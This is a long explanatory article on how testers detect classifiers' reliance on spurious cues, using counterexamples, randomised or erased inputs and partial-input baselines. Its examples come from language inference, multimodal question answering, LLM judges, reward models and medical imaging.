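In an experiment on natural language inference, accuracy on counterexamples fell well below the chance level of about a third. Kaushik and colleagues trained a network on hypotheses alone, without the premises, and it classified 69.0% of the original pairs correctly. Workers had rewritten each premise twice, so that the same hypothesis received each of the two other labels in turn. Because the network's input included only the hypothesis, its answer stayed the same for both rewritten pairs. If that answer had been right for the original pair, it was now wrong for both; if it had been wrong, it was now right for one of the two. The expected accuracy on the rewritten pairs was therefore half of the remaining 31%, or 15.5%, and the researchers measured 15.4%.

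Counterexamples test whether a classifier ignores irrelevant features, and minimal edits test whether it responds to relevant ones. A judge that gave every answer the same verdict would pass every test that changes only the format, so *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) combines tests in which the verdict should stay the same with tests in which it should flip.

The word "counterfactual" can refer to either kind of change, so readers need to check whether the right answer changed. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced a mathematical rule in each problem with an invented one, such as a new order of operations, and counted an answer as right only if it followed the new rule. The larger of their two models scored 74.8% on ordinary problems and 41.2% on the altered ones. This shows that the model has trouble applying an unfamiliar rule, but it does not show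 that the model relies on an irrelevant feature.

### Counterexamples as training data

Researchers also use "counterexample" to mean a training input on which a cue fails, such as a photograph of a cow on a beach. It can also mean any input that a model gets wrong. A test input with randomised cues need not be either, because the tester doesn't train the classifier on it and a good classifier answers it correctly.

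Adding training inputs on which a shortcut cue fails might lead a network to drop the cue without learning the intended rule. Jha, Lovering and Pavlick studied this in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* (2020), using sequences of ten numbers. A strong feature determined the label. In the easiest version, it was whether the number 1 appeared, and in the hardest, whether any number appeared twice in a row. The weak feature was whether the number 2 appeared. The initial training set had 200,000 sequences, half with both features and the label 1, and half with neither feature and the label 0. A network could fit this data perfectly by looking for a 2.

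The researchers then added two kinds of counterexample, from 0 to 100,000 of each. Weak-only sequences contained a 2 but lacked the strong feature, so they were labeled 0. Strong-only sequences had the strong feature but no 2, so they were labeled 1. The researchers trained 1,191 small networks in all and tested each on 10,000 sequences of each of the four types.

Adding weak-only sequences to the training data made networks more accurate on those sequences but had no significant effect on strong-only ones. The networks stopped labelling every sequence with a 2 as 1, but many still labelled every sequence without a 2 as 0. With the harder strong features, networks could classify the other three types perfectly and still do badly on strong-only sequences, because they had learned the strong feature but used it only when a 2 was present. If a tester randomised the weak feature, all four types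 would be equally common, so a network that got every strong-only sequence wrong and all the others right would have a counterexample accuracy of 75%.

With up to about 2,000 strong-only sequences, or 1% of the training data, networks mostly replaced one bad rule with another and began to answer 1 when there was no 2. Their accuracy on strong-only sequences improved, but their accuracy on sequences with neither feature stayed flat or fell. With more strong-only sequences, accuracy rose on all four types, which suggests that the networks had started to use the strong feature.

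Whether a network adopted the strong feature depended on how hard that feature was to detect and on which counterexamples the network saw. For the easiest feature, one weak-only sequence for every 10,000 with both features was enough for the network to adopt it. For the hardest, even equal numbers of the two were not enough unless there were also many strong-only sequences. Jha and colleagues point out that in real language tasks, people can often write weak-only examples from templates, while strong-only ones are difficult or impossible to get. They used small networks trained from scratch on artificial data with only one weak feature, so the thresholds may not carry over to large language models. Their findings do fit the film reviews, where revising both positive and negative reviews supplied both kinds of counterexample in similar numbers.

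*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find training counterexamples without naming the cue beforehand. An image generator alters a training photograph until the classifier changes its answer. A teacher, which can be a person or a program, then compares the two images. Suppose the classifier is meant to recognise smiles, and the generator has changed its answer by fading a copyright tag in the corner. The person is still smiling, so the new answer is wrong. The altered photograph joins the training data with its original label, and the classifier trains again with an example where relying on the tag gives the wrong answer.

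The score was the average of the accuracies for each combination of class and cue, so relying on the cue could not raise it. With 1,000 training images and a strong correlation between smiles and tags, the score rose from 51.3% to 79.6%. On microscope images of ovarian follicles, where size was a spurious cue for the stage of development, it rose from 65.9% to 83.9%. On tissue images from different hospitals, it rose from 55.3% to 78.7%, but a competing method that received labels for the cue reached 81.3%.

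In most of these experiments, the teacher was another network trained on data without the artificial correlation. A developer who had that data could train on it directly, so the results show what the method can do with a very good teacher. On a simple artificial data set, a human teacher also improved the classifier, while a teacher that answered at random reduced its accuracy to chance. Accuracy on the artificial data was 94.5% with the preferred generator but stayed at 51.1% with two of the three alternatives tested.

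### Language models answering questions

A language model that answers multiple-choice questions acts as a classifier whose classes are the options. The names and order of the options are irrelevant features, and a tester can randomise both without changing their content.

Satla and Nagaraj tested 41 versions of language models on 60 reasoning questions, on topics such as dates and the positions of shuffled objects. Each model answered every question in its original form, with the options renamed, with the options reordered, and then in its original form again. In one group of 18 versions, renaming the options changed about 7 more answers in 100 than repeating the original question did, and reordering them changed about 8 more. In a second group of ten, the figures were 12 and 17. In a third group of thirteen, both were below 1. The groups differ in both models and settings, so the study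 doesn't show why their results differ, but it does show that renaming and reordering have almost no effect on some models.

Reordering changed 113 of the second group's 500 answers to questions with a definite answer, while repetition changed 26. Accuracy still rose by 3 points, because 48 answers went from wrong to right and 33 went from right to wrong. A stricter score counts only the questions that a model gets right in every version. GPT-4o got 39 of 50 questions right in the original form but 31 right in all three arrangements.

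*Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) tested four models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on six data sets, and also found that the order of the options had the largest effect. Average consistency was 0.41 when the order changed, about 0.80 when the option labels or the format changed, and 0.91 when the question was paraphrased. Consistency was lower on the data sets about values and beliefs, whose questions have no right answer.

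Such changes can also lower accuracy. *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (2026) had models classify rows of tables, then renamed and reordered the options. This changed 14% to 30% of the answers of language models with downloadable weights and lowered their F1, averaged over the classes, by up to 11.5 points. Most decision models lost at most 1.3 points, though one of them sorts the options before processing them, so it never receives the new order. Another decision model, GPT-6 Luna Decisions, always gave the same answer to an identical request, but reordering the options changed some of its answers. At least 92% of those changes were to the option now listed first, which identifies the first position as the cue.

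A small drop in accuracy is reassuring only if the test disrupts the cue the model might be relying on. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026) reports that shuffling the wrong options on medical questions lowered its model's accuracy from 83.6% to 82.5%, and cites earlier work in which similar changes lowered the accuracy of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 4% to 6%. As described, the test leaves the correct option where it was, so a model that had learned which position is usually correct would keep its score.

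Testers can change the names or the numbers in a maths problem. Changing a name doesn't affect the correct answer, but changing the numbers usually does, so testers can compare accuracy before and after the change but can't score a model by how often its answer changes. *MGSM-Pro* (2026) makes both kinds of change in several languages. The median drop in accuracy was nearly three times as large in Twi, a language of Ghana, as in Chinese. New numbers can also make the arithmetic harder, so memorised problems and other shortcuts may not explain all of such a drop.

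### Judges and reward models

For judges that compare two answers, the order of the answers is an obvious irrelevant feature. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), swapping the order changed between 19 and 47 of 100 verdicts in four small judges, while repeating the original order changed none. Larger and newer judges do much better. Lukassen and colleagues found an excess of 37 and 21 verdicts in 100 for two judges from 2024, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and at most 6 for five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Order clearly affected all eight decision models, despite instructions to ignore it.

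The 2026 judges still respond to other cues. In more than 13,000 prompts, Lukassen and colleagues changed things such as the order, length, tone, citations and supposed authorship of answers. The five judges' average accuracy fell by 3 to 6 points on pairs of real responses to users' questions and by 12 to 17 points on maths and science questions. The maths and science tests include the rewrites in an emotional tone, though, which may have made the better answer worse. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated padded answers higher, while the 2026 judges rated them lower, so a test that padded only the worse answer would have missed the newer judges' sensitivity to length.

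The wording of the instructions is another irrelevant feature. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave 25 judges 880 items under two wordings of the same request and found that rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks. The effect on rating a summary's coherence from one to five was about three times as large as on the next most affected task.

Wu and colleagues tested ten of the highest-scoring reward models of early 2025 with 28 changes to their inputs, including differently formatted maths answers, typing errors, paraphrases, extra spaces around punctuation and renamed variables in code. Accuracy fell substantially across models and types of change, in many cases to below chance. The below-chance results came mostly from deliberately misleading changes, such as adding the comment "bad" to every line of correct code and "good" to every line of incorrect code. Because these cues always point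 to the wrong response, a reward model that follows them will score close to zero.

Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give similar scores to a response and its paraphrase. Altering chat responses lowered an ordinarily trained model's accuracy from 93.6% to 78.3%, and the new model's from 90.5% to 82.6%. The training also helped with kinds of changes it hadn't included. But a smaller drop doesn't always mean a better model. In one of the four prompt categories, the drop shrank from 9.2 to 5.8 points, yet the new model was less accurate than the ordinary one both before the changes (78.9% against 84.6%) and after them (73.1% against 75.3%).

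## How random examples are built and scored

A tester makes random examples by shuffling or erasing the salient features of test inputs, then runs an existing classifier on them. A partial-input baseline withholds those features during training too, so it tests a new classifier.

*A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) uses shuffling to check whether its model relies on the written question when it picks an answer from a list of options. The check pairs each question with the options from a different question, and still counts the answer to that other question as correct. The accuracy of a model that relies on the question should therefore fall to chance.

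In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models by erasing the pictures. They asked 20 vision-language models, which take images and text, 960 questions about pictures, then repeated the questions without the pictures. Models that can run without an image received only the question and the answer options, while the rest received a plain grey image of the original size.

A network retrained on partly erased images can classify them much more accurately than one trained on whole images. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, blanked out a random 95% of the pixels in each picture of CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. A network trained on whole photographs classified 10.0% of these pictures correctly, which is chance. A new network trained on photographs with 95% of their pixels missing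 got 50.3% right. The remaining pixels held a good deal of information about the class, but the original network couldn't use it in that form. Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016), in *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, found a similar gap after blacking out the objects in photographs from 1,000 classes. An ordinary network classified 3.8% of them correctly, and one trained on such pictures classified 14.4% correctly.

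| Operation | Model tested | What a score above chance shows |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling the salient part | The existing classifier | It uses the rest of the input even when a different salient part is present |
| Erasing the salient part | The existing classifier | It can use the rest of the input when the salient part is missing |
| Partial-input baseline | A new classifier | The rest of the input predicts the label in this dataset |

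### Labels and chance levels

Testers score all three operations against the original label. When the classes are unequal, they compare the score with the share of the most common class rather than with 1/k.

Medical studies often report the AUC, or area under the curve, instead of accuracy. The AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to one without it. A classifier with no information has an AUC of 0.5, however rare the disease is. In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) confirmed this by training and testing a network on blank images. Its AUC was 0.50, which also suggests that nothing else in their procedure revealed the labels.

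For multiple-choice questions with different numbers of options, chance accuracy is the average of 1/k over the questions, where k is the number of options in each question. If half the questions have two options and half have four, chance is 37.5%. Some options are correct more often than others. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* therefore includes a baseline that ignores the question and picks whichever option was most often correct in the training data. This baseline scored 28.1%, so a model with a similar score on shuffled questions may have learned only which answers are common.

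Researchers sometimes divide a model's accuracy without the image by its accuracy with it, but this ratio gives credit for guessing. On yes/no questions, a model with 80% accuracy would keep 63% of it by tossing a coin. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, subtract chance first:

Retention = (accuracy without image − chance) / (accuracy with image − chance)

The correction for chance can be large. One small model kept 0.83 of its accuracy on one set of visual questions, but only 0.27 after the correction. On another set, the figure fell from 0.85 to 0.66. The figures for the first set imply that the model's accuracy with images was only about 1.3 times chance, so most of the accuracy it kept came from guessing.

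Ye and colleagues also built a test on which a model that receives no image scores zero. Each question comes with two images that differ in one fact, so the correct answers differ. For example, the question might ask for the horizontal coordinate of the lowest point in a plot, which is −1 in one image and 6 in the other. The test counts a pair only if both answers are right, and a model that always gives its most probable answer will give the same answer to both if it receives no image.

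### Abstention and confidence

No answer to a random example is justified, so a classifier that can abstain should do so. If a model is given four-option questions with the images missing, abstains on 60% of them and guesses the rest, its expected accuracy over all the questions is 10%. A model that always guesses would be expected to score 25%, although it has behaved worse. Testers therefore need to report both how often a model abstains and how accurate it is when it answers.

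Many models rarely abstain. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images in 20 fields and gave them to models without the images. On average, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the other models described details of the missing image, with no sign of doubt, more than 60% of the time. With added instructions of a kind common in evaluations, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

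The wording of the instructions affects these rates. A model told to reply with only a letter has little opportunity to report that the image is missing. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) gives models blank, noisy or unrelated images with such an instruction, and a second language model checks whether each response mentions a missing image or expresses uncertainty. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) also supplies wrong images from the right field, such as another patient's scan. After models were trained to decline, most of the remaining failures involved wrong images that were hard to tell from valid ones.

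Adding an explicit option to abstain makes less difference than one might expect. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave language models the answer options for school science questions without the questions, and in one experiment added "I don't know" as a fifth option. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy fell from 52.9% to 48.5%, and GPT-4.1's from 51.8% to 50.8%. However, the instructions were to use any strategy necessary to find the answer, which discourages abstaining.

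Many classifiers must choose a class, but their probabilities can still indicate uncertainty. When the salient part is missing, the probabilities should be close to each class's overall share. A classifier that gives both classes a probability of 0.5 and one that gives its choice 0.99 can both score 50% on random examples, so accuracy alone cannot distinguish them. The second, however, will give confident, unfounded answers when an image is missing in actual use. For each of several kinds of medical image, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis 200 times without supplying an image. It reported disease far more often than normal findings, and common diagnoses included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

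A model's confidence can also help explain why it answered correctly. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) reports that models answered over 15% of the questions in existing visual tests correctly without the image. It counts a correct answer as luck if the model gave no option a probability of at least 65%, and otherwise looks for a strong prior belief or a badly framed question. The 65% cut-off is arbitrary, and a weak cue can raise accuracy without making a model confident, so some answers counted as luck may reflect real information.

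### Hypothesis-only baselines

The best-known partial-input baselines come from natural language inference, where a classifier that receives only the hypothesis should do no better than chance. SNLI is a collection of 570,000 pairs whose premises are image captions. Paid workers read each caption and wrote one hypothesis that followed from it, one that contradicted it and one that did neither. Their habits in writing each kind of hypothesis left cues to its label.

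*Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) describes a 2018 experiment in which Poliak and colleagues trained a network on the hypotheses alone. The network scored 35 percentage points higher than always guessing the most common class would. Srikanth and Rudinger's own hypothesis-only network, a version of the language model RoBERTa, scored 70%, and the same kind of network trained on both the premise and the hypothesis scored 91%. A model trained on both sentences may learn to use the premise even though it could get most answers right without it, but researchers often took such results as a sign that these models also relied on cues in the hypothesis.

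To find out, Srikanth and Rudinger selected test pairs that either the hypothesis-only network or a simple classifier that counts words and short phrases had labelled correctly, since these pairs were likely to contain cues. They then rewrote each premise so that the correct label changed, and left the hypothesis alone. In one pair, the premise described a girl walking an ox in a lush green field and the hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." After the edit, the girl was sitting on an ox in the Sahara, and the label changed from contradiction to entailment, which means that the hypothesis follows from the premise. A classifier that relies only on the hypothesis would repeat its old answer, which is now wrong.

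They made 50 edits for each of the six possible changes of label. One author wrote the edits, and the other labelled the new pairs without seeing the intended labels. The two agreed on about 85% of the pairs, which gives a score of 0.78 after correcting for chance.

| Original label | New label | Accuracy of the full network |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Neutral | 76% |
| Entailment | Contradiction | 76% |
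| Neutral | Entailment | 42% |
| Neutral | Contradiction | 78% |
| Contradiction | Entailment | 90% |
| Contradiction | Neutral | 78% |

The average is 73%, compared with 16% for the simple classifier. The full network therefore used the premise on most of these pairs, even though the researchers had picked them for their misleading cues. Disputed labels may explain some of the shortfall from 91%, but 42% is too low for them to explain all of it. The network seems to have been especially likely to answer "neutral" when that was wrong.

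Srikanth and Rudinger repeated the experiment on the related task of classifying whether a new piece of information makes a hypothesis more or less likely. A network given only the new information scored 65%, and one given everything scored 82%. On 300 examples with edited hypotheses, the full network scored about 75% and the simple classifier scored 24%.

Shuffling the premises gives similar evidence without any editing. Hu and colleagues' network lost much of its accuracy when they did this, so it too was using the premises.

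A high partial-input score is thus a reason to test the full model. The model may still rely on unintended cues when the score is low, because some cues are visible only in the full input.

### Pixels that mean nothing to people

Carter and colleagues also looked for small parts of an image that are enough for a classifier to give the same answer as it does for the whole image. Their procedure starts with the whole image and repeatedly blanks out the pixel whose removal least reduces the classifier's confidence in that answer. It stops when 5% of the pixels remain, or about 50 in a CIFAR-10 photograph.

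Three networks trained on whole photographs were almost as accurate on these scattered pixels as on the originals. One scored 92.5% on both, and another fell only from 95.2% to 94.8%. The networks' average confidence was slightly higher on the scattered pixels than on the whole photographs. Four people who tried to classify 100 of the reduced images got 19.2% right, compared with about 94% for people shown whole photographs. Colour probably explains most of the four people's small advantage over the 10% expected by chance, since a patch of blue suggests an aeroplane, a ship or a bird.

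The procedure searches for pixels that keep the classifier's confidence high, so the high accuracy is partly a result of the search. The accuracy also depends on which network is tested. One network classified the pixel subsets selected for it with 94.8% accuracy, but a second network with the same design and training data scored only 25.8% on them. The result shows that a network can be confident about pixels in which a person would recognise nothing, but not that it relies on those pixels when it classifies a whole photograph.

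Carter and colleagues trained new networks on the subsets alone to find out whether the selected pixels carry real information about the classes. These networks scored 92.5% to 95.0% on the subsets of test images, about the same as ordinary networks score on whole photographs. On ImageNet, a network trained on 10% of the pixels scored 71.4%, and one trained on whole images scored about 77.5%. Many of the selected pixels lay near the borders of the picture, away from the object. For a pizza they traced the plate and the table, and for a traffic light they were in the sky.

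Carter and colleagues conclude that the datasets contain statistical patterns that are useful for classification but meaningless to people, but their experiment leaves another explanation open. An existing network processed each whole photograph and determined which pixels to keep, in both the training and test images. The selection of pixels may have encoded that network's prediction, and the new networks may have learned to decode it. A random selection cannot encode a prediction, and networks trained on randomly chosen pixels scored 50% to 54%. That is still about five times chance, but random pixels include parts of the object, and nobody measured how well people could classify the resulting images.

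### Diagnosis with the organ covered

Covering a lesion or an organ gives a clearer division between salient and irrelevant features. Bissoto and colleagues blacked out the lesions in photographs of skin, then covered each lesion's outline with a box, and finally enlarged the box to about 70% of the image to hide the lesion's size. A network trained and tested on the last version still had an AUC above 0.67, far higher than the 0.50 for blank images. A group of 157 German dermatologists had an AUC of 0.67 on uncovered lesions, but they judged a different set of images, so the comparison doesn't show that the network was better than they were.

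In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) ran both kinds of test on 93,203 chest X-rays. They trained networks to detect five conditions from whole images, from images with the lungs covered and from images showing only the lungs, then tested each network on every version. Networks trained and tested with a box over the lungs had an AUC of at least 0.74 on every condition and scored lowest on pneumonia. Every network scored between 0.85 and 0.93 on effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, when tested on the version it was trained on.

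Some of this information could come from the patient's age or sex, or from the direction of the X-ray, all of which a network might infer from what was left. Sourget and colleagues therefore trained a simple model on only those three facts. It reached 0.60 on pneumonia and 0.72 on effusion, so the three facts can account for only part of the result.

For all five conditions, the networks trained on whole X-rays were also more accurate when the lungs were covered than when everything else was covered. This is stronger evidence against them than the partial-input scores, because it comes from testing these networks directly. But some of the area outside the lungs is relevant, since one of the five conditions is an enlarged heart, and the heart stays visible when only the lungs are covered. To check how much a clinician could still see, the researchers showed covered images to a radiology resident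 with five years' experience. The resident found 2 of the 35 conditions present, one of them an enlarged heart.

The cues seem largely specific to the dataset. On X-rays from another collection, the networks trained on images without lungs scored between 0.51 and 0.63, and those trained on whole images scored between 0.56 and 0.72.

The same method gave a different result on 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Networks trained and tested on the disc alone had an AUC of 0.78, while those trained and tested on photographs with a box covering the disc had 0.44, which is close to chance. This is consistent with networks using the disc, although they could still be using the wrong property of it, such as its size.

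### Multimodal models without the image

Large multimodal models can often answer questions about images they were not given. Asadi and colleagues tested four models on six sets of questions and report that, on average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images. That ratio is not corrected for chance, and one of the six sets has only yes/no questions. The table below applies Ye and colleagues' correction to three of the sets, which cover college subjects (MMMU-Pro), medicine (MedXpertQA-MM) and microscopy (MicroVQA). The last two rows use Kang and colleagues' results for newer models on two-option questions.

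| Questions | Chance | Model | Accuracy without images | Accuracy with images | Retention above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 25% | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 0.45 |
| MMMU-Pro | 25% | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 0.35 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 20% | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 0.52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 20% | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 0.31 |
| MicroVQA | 20% | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 0.57 |
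| MicroVQA | 20% | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 0.25 |
| HumanVQA | 50% | GPT-6 Luna | 54.3% | 88.4% | 0.11 |
| HumanVQA | 50% | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 55.2% | 93.5% | 0.12 |

The newer models' lower retention is probably due more to the questions than to the models. GPT-4.1 scored only 59.6% on Kang and colleagues' questions without the images, the highest of all 20 models. Many of these questions test spatial relations, negation or small details, which general knowledge rarely answers. Kang and colleagues also kept only one wrong option for each question, chosen at random, so models can infer less from the options. With 960 questions, the standard error at chance is 1.6 points, so 54% and 55% are probably above chance, but not by much.

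Results for other question sets vary as widely. *VMMU* (2025), a set of Vietnamese exam questions with images, reports average accuracy of 51.5% without the image and 64.0% for Gemini 3 Pro, where chance is 25.9%. *MMGist* (2026) found that language models could answer 66.7% of the questions in AI2D, a set about science diagrams, from the text alone. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), by contrast, removing the image lowered accuracy by 34 to 61 points on the easiest version of each question.

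Asadi and colleagues propose removing every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without seeing the image. With three models, this removed about three quarters of each of the three larger sets in the table. But many of those correct answers may have been lucky. If three models guessed independently, at least one would be right on 49% of five-option questions (1 − 0.8³), and the method would remove all of those. It also leaves only questions that every model got wrong without the image. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the remaining microscopy questions, which is below chance, so the score is not a fair measure of how well it uses images.

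### Knowledge, inference or memory

A model might answer correctly without the image or the question because it has learned the subject, because the options give the answer away, or because it has memorised the test. Comparing results on different partial inputs helps to separate these explanations. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) tests models on four versions of each item: the full item, the item without the question, the item without the image, and the answer options alone. It scores every version against the original answer.

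A model can often pick the right answer from the options alone. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports 51% accuracy on the ten-option version of MMMU-Pro without the image or the question, where chance is 10%. Ye and colleagues found that even on questions without options, Gemma 3 kept about three quarters of its accuracy when the images were removed, so the question text must have been enough to answer many of them. The same model scored zero on their paired plots, which cannot be answered from general knowledge or the wording of the question.

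Balepur and colleagues tested how 12 language models choose among answer options when the question is missing. They used 1,000 questions from each of three collections, and all the models scored well above chance. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on the school science questions, where chance is 25%. The researchers also classified 180 written explanations from three of the models, some of which relied on superficial cues. For example, one model chose the correct option, a car engine, because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. When the researchers changed the correct option to a gas stove, the model answered incorrectly.

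More often, the explanations recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to work out the missing question. When a model tried to guess the science question, its guess matched the original in meaning 83% of the time if it chose the right answer and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one. Balepur and colleagues argue that such inference takes skill and need not be a flaw, but the test can still reward something other than answering the question asked. The explanations may also not reliably show how a model reached its answer, although they passed several checks, including mentioning duplicate options that the researchers had planted.

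A model could also guess a question correctly because it remembers it. None of the guessed questions matched the originals word for word, but a model might remember what a question was about without remembering its exact wording. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports that the strongest of twelve models reconstructed about 25% of hidden medical questions from their four answer options. Models that reconstructed more questions also scored higher on the ordinary test, which either memorisation or better medical knowledge could explain.

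Asadi and colleagues found signs that models' familiarity with the tests affects their results. Naming the dataset raised models' accuracy when they had no images. GPT-5.1 also did worse when told that the image was missing and asked to guess than when given the same question without that warning. Tests that tell models to guess may therefore underestimate how much models can get from the text.

Another of their experiments makes memorisation an unlikely explanation. They trained a small text-only language model on the public questions and answers from a large chest X-ray question set, without the images. The model had been released a year before the set. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading multimodal models they compared, and beat radiologists by more than 10 percentage points on average. The questions and options must contain patterns that carry over to new items. Like any partial-input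 baseline, this result doesn't show that the multimodal models used those patterns. For models whose training data is unknown, testers would need new, unpublished questions to distinguish memorisation from the other two explanations.

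## Both tests applied to the same classifiers

The two tests are easiest to interpret when the tester knows every feature in the data. Shah and colleagues generated such data. Each input was a list of 50 numbers, any one of which was enough to identify which of two classes the input belonged to. The simplest number was positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single cut-off separated the classes. For each of the other 49, the classes occupied five alternating bands of values, so separating them took four cut-offs.

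Suppose the designers want a network to use the 49 complex features. Randomising the simple feature then makes counterexamples, and randomising all the complex ones makes random examples. Shah and colleagues scored the networks with an AUC based on precision and recall. Like the AUC in medical studies, it is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a useless one when the classes are balanced. It fell to 0.50 on the counterexamples and stayed at 1.00 on the random examples. The networks had learned to use only the simple feature, and raising the number of complex features to 249 made no difference.

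The complex numbers were not too hard to learn, since the same kinds of network reached 100% accuracy with them when the researchers removed the simple number from the data. Shah and colleagues also proved that a small network trained on a simplified version of the data ends up with larger weights on the simple number than on a complex one, by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the length of the input.

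They repeated the experiment with images that joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph. One class paired a zero with a car, and the other paired a one with a truck. Four standard image networks classified these perfectly. Randomising the photographs left the distribution of the networks' scores almost unchanged, while randomising the digits shuffled the scores between the classes. The networks had ignored the vehicles, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone. A separate experiment supports this conclusion. The researchers searched for one small pattern that would ruin a network's accuracy when added to every image, and 99.3% of the pattern fell on the digit.

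A network may rely on a simple feature even when a complex one is more reliable. In another version of the data, the simple number was ambiguous for 10% of inputs, so a classifier that used only that number could be right at most 95% of the time. The complex numbers still predicted the class perfectly. One network scored 0.949 on ordinary test data, 0.946 with the complex numbers randomised and 0.498 with the simple number randomised. For all six networks in this experiment, the sum of the two randomised scores is within 0.005 of the value given by the two-class identity.

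Relying on the simple number lowered these networks' accuracy by about five points. Someone could detect this loss from the standard accuracy only by knowing that 100% was possible. On the training data the networks scored 98.4% to 99.9%, more than the simple number alone allows, so they had probably memorised many of the ambiguous inputs. Neither combining several networks nor training on deliberately perturbed inputs removed the preference for the simple number. Shah and colleagues suggest that spurious cues in real data have so much influence because they tend to be simple, but their artificial data cannot confirm this.

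### Objects and backgrounds

The background of a photograph only partly predicts its class, and a network can use both the background and the object. Xiao and colleagues measured the use of each on ImageNet photographs grouped into nine classes: dogs, birds, vehicles, reptiles, carnivores, insects, instruments, primates and fish. The test set has 450 images of each class, so chance accuracy is 11.1%.

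Three altered versions of the test set matter most here. In the background-only version, the researchers removed the rectangle containing the object and filled the gap with copies of the largest remaining strip of background. They avoided software that invents a plausible filling, because it might have learned to fill a gap in a flower with an insect. In the other two versions, each object appears on one of these filled-in backgrounds, taken from an image of the same class in one version and of a random class in the other. The images with random-class backgrounds are counterexamples, and the background-only images are random examples made by erasing the object.

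They tested five networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and five trained only on photographs from the nine classes. The table gives accuracies in per cent. The last column is what Xiao and colleagues call the background gap, the accuracy on same-class backgrounds minus the accuracy on random backgrounds.

| Network | Training classes | Originals | Background only | Same-class background | Random background | Gap |
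|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-v3 | 1,000 | 91.0 | 15.7 | 69.7 | 56.1 | 13.6 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 1,000 | 95.6 | 11.9 | 79.7 | 67.8 | 11.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 1,000 | 96.2 | 17.8 | 82.3 | 76.3 | 6.0 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 1,000 | 95.8 | 20.7 | 81.7 | 73.0 | 8.7 |
| DPN-92 | 1,000 | 96.8 | 20.6 | 85.4 | 77.6 | 7.8 |
| AlexNet | 9 | 86.7 | 41.5 | 76.2 | 54.2 | 22.0 |
| ShuffleNet | 9 | 95.7 | 43.6 | 86.7 | 69.4 | 17.3 |
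| ResNet-50 | 9 | 96.3 | 43.6 | 89.9 | 75.6 | 14.3 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 9 | 97.2 | 45.1 | 90.6 | 78.0 | 12.6 |
| VGG16 | 9 | 97.6 | 45.7 | 91.0 | 78.0 | 13.0 |

The two ResNet-50 networks have the same design and almost the same accuracy on the original images. On random backgrounds they scored 76.3% and 75.6%, a difference small enough to be sampling error. But the nine-class network recognised 43.6% of the images from the background alone, and the ImageNet network only 17.8%. A tester who used only counterexamples would have missed this difference and concluded that the networks depend on backgrounds equally.

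The same-class backgrounds help explain how such different networks got the same score. The ImageNet network lost 13.9 points between the originals and the same-class backgrounds and another 6.0 on random backgrounds, for a total of 19.9. The nine-class network lost 6.4 and then 14.3, for a total of 20.7. Pasting therefore caused most of the first network's drop, while the loss of class information caused most of the second's, a difference the totals don't show.

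Xiao and colleagues could not explain why the ImageNet networks depend less on backgrounds. They suspected the larger number of classes, since telling one breed of dog from another requires looking at the dog. But training on 144 narrow classes instead of nine broad ones reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and more training data hardly changed it.

Part of the difference on background-only images may come from the classes each network can output. Only 370 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes belong to the nine groups. Given a picture of an empty lake shore, an ImageNet network can output "lakeside", which describes the picture well but would presumably count as an error. A nine-class network can only output an animal, vehicle or instrument class. The experiment with 144 narrow classes does not test this explanation, because all of those classes belonged to the nine groups.

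The two tests also rank the ImageNet networks differently. EfficientNet-b0 scored close to chance on backgrounds alone, the best result of the five, but its gap of 11.9 points was the second largest. So its answers depended on the background when an object was present, even though it could infer little from the background alone. The background-only test would not have revealed this dependence by itself.

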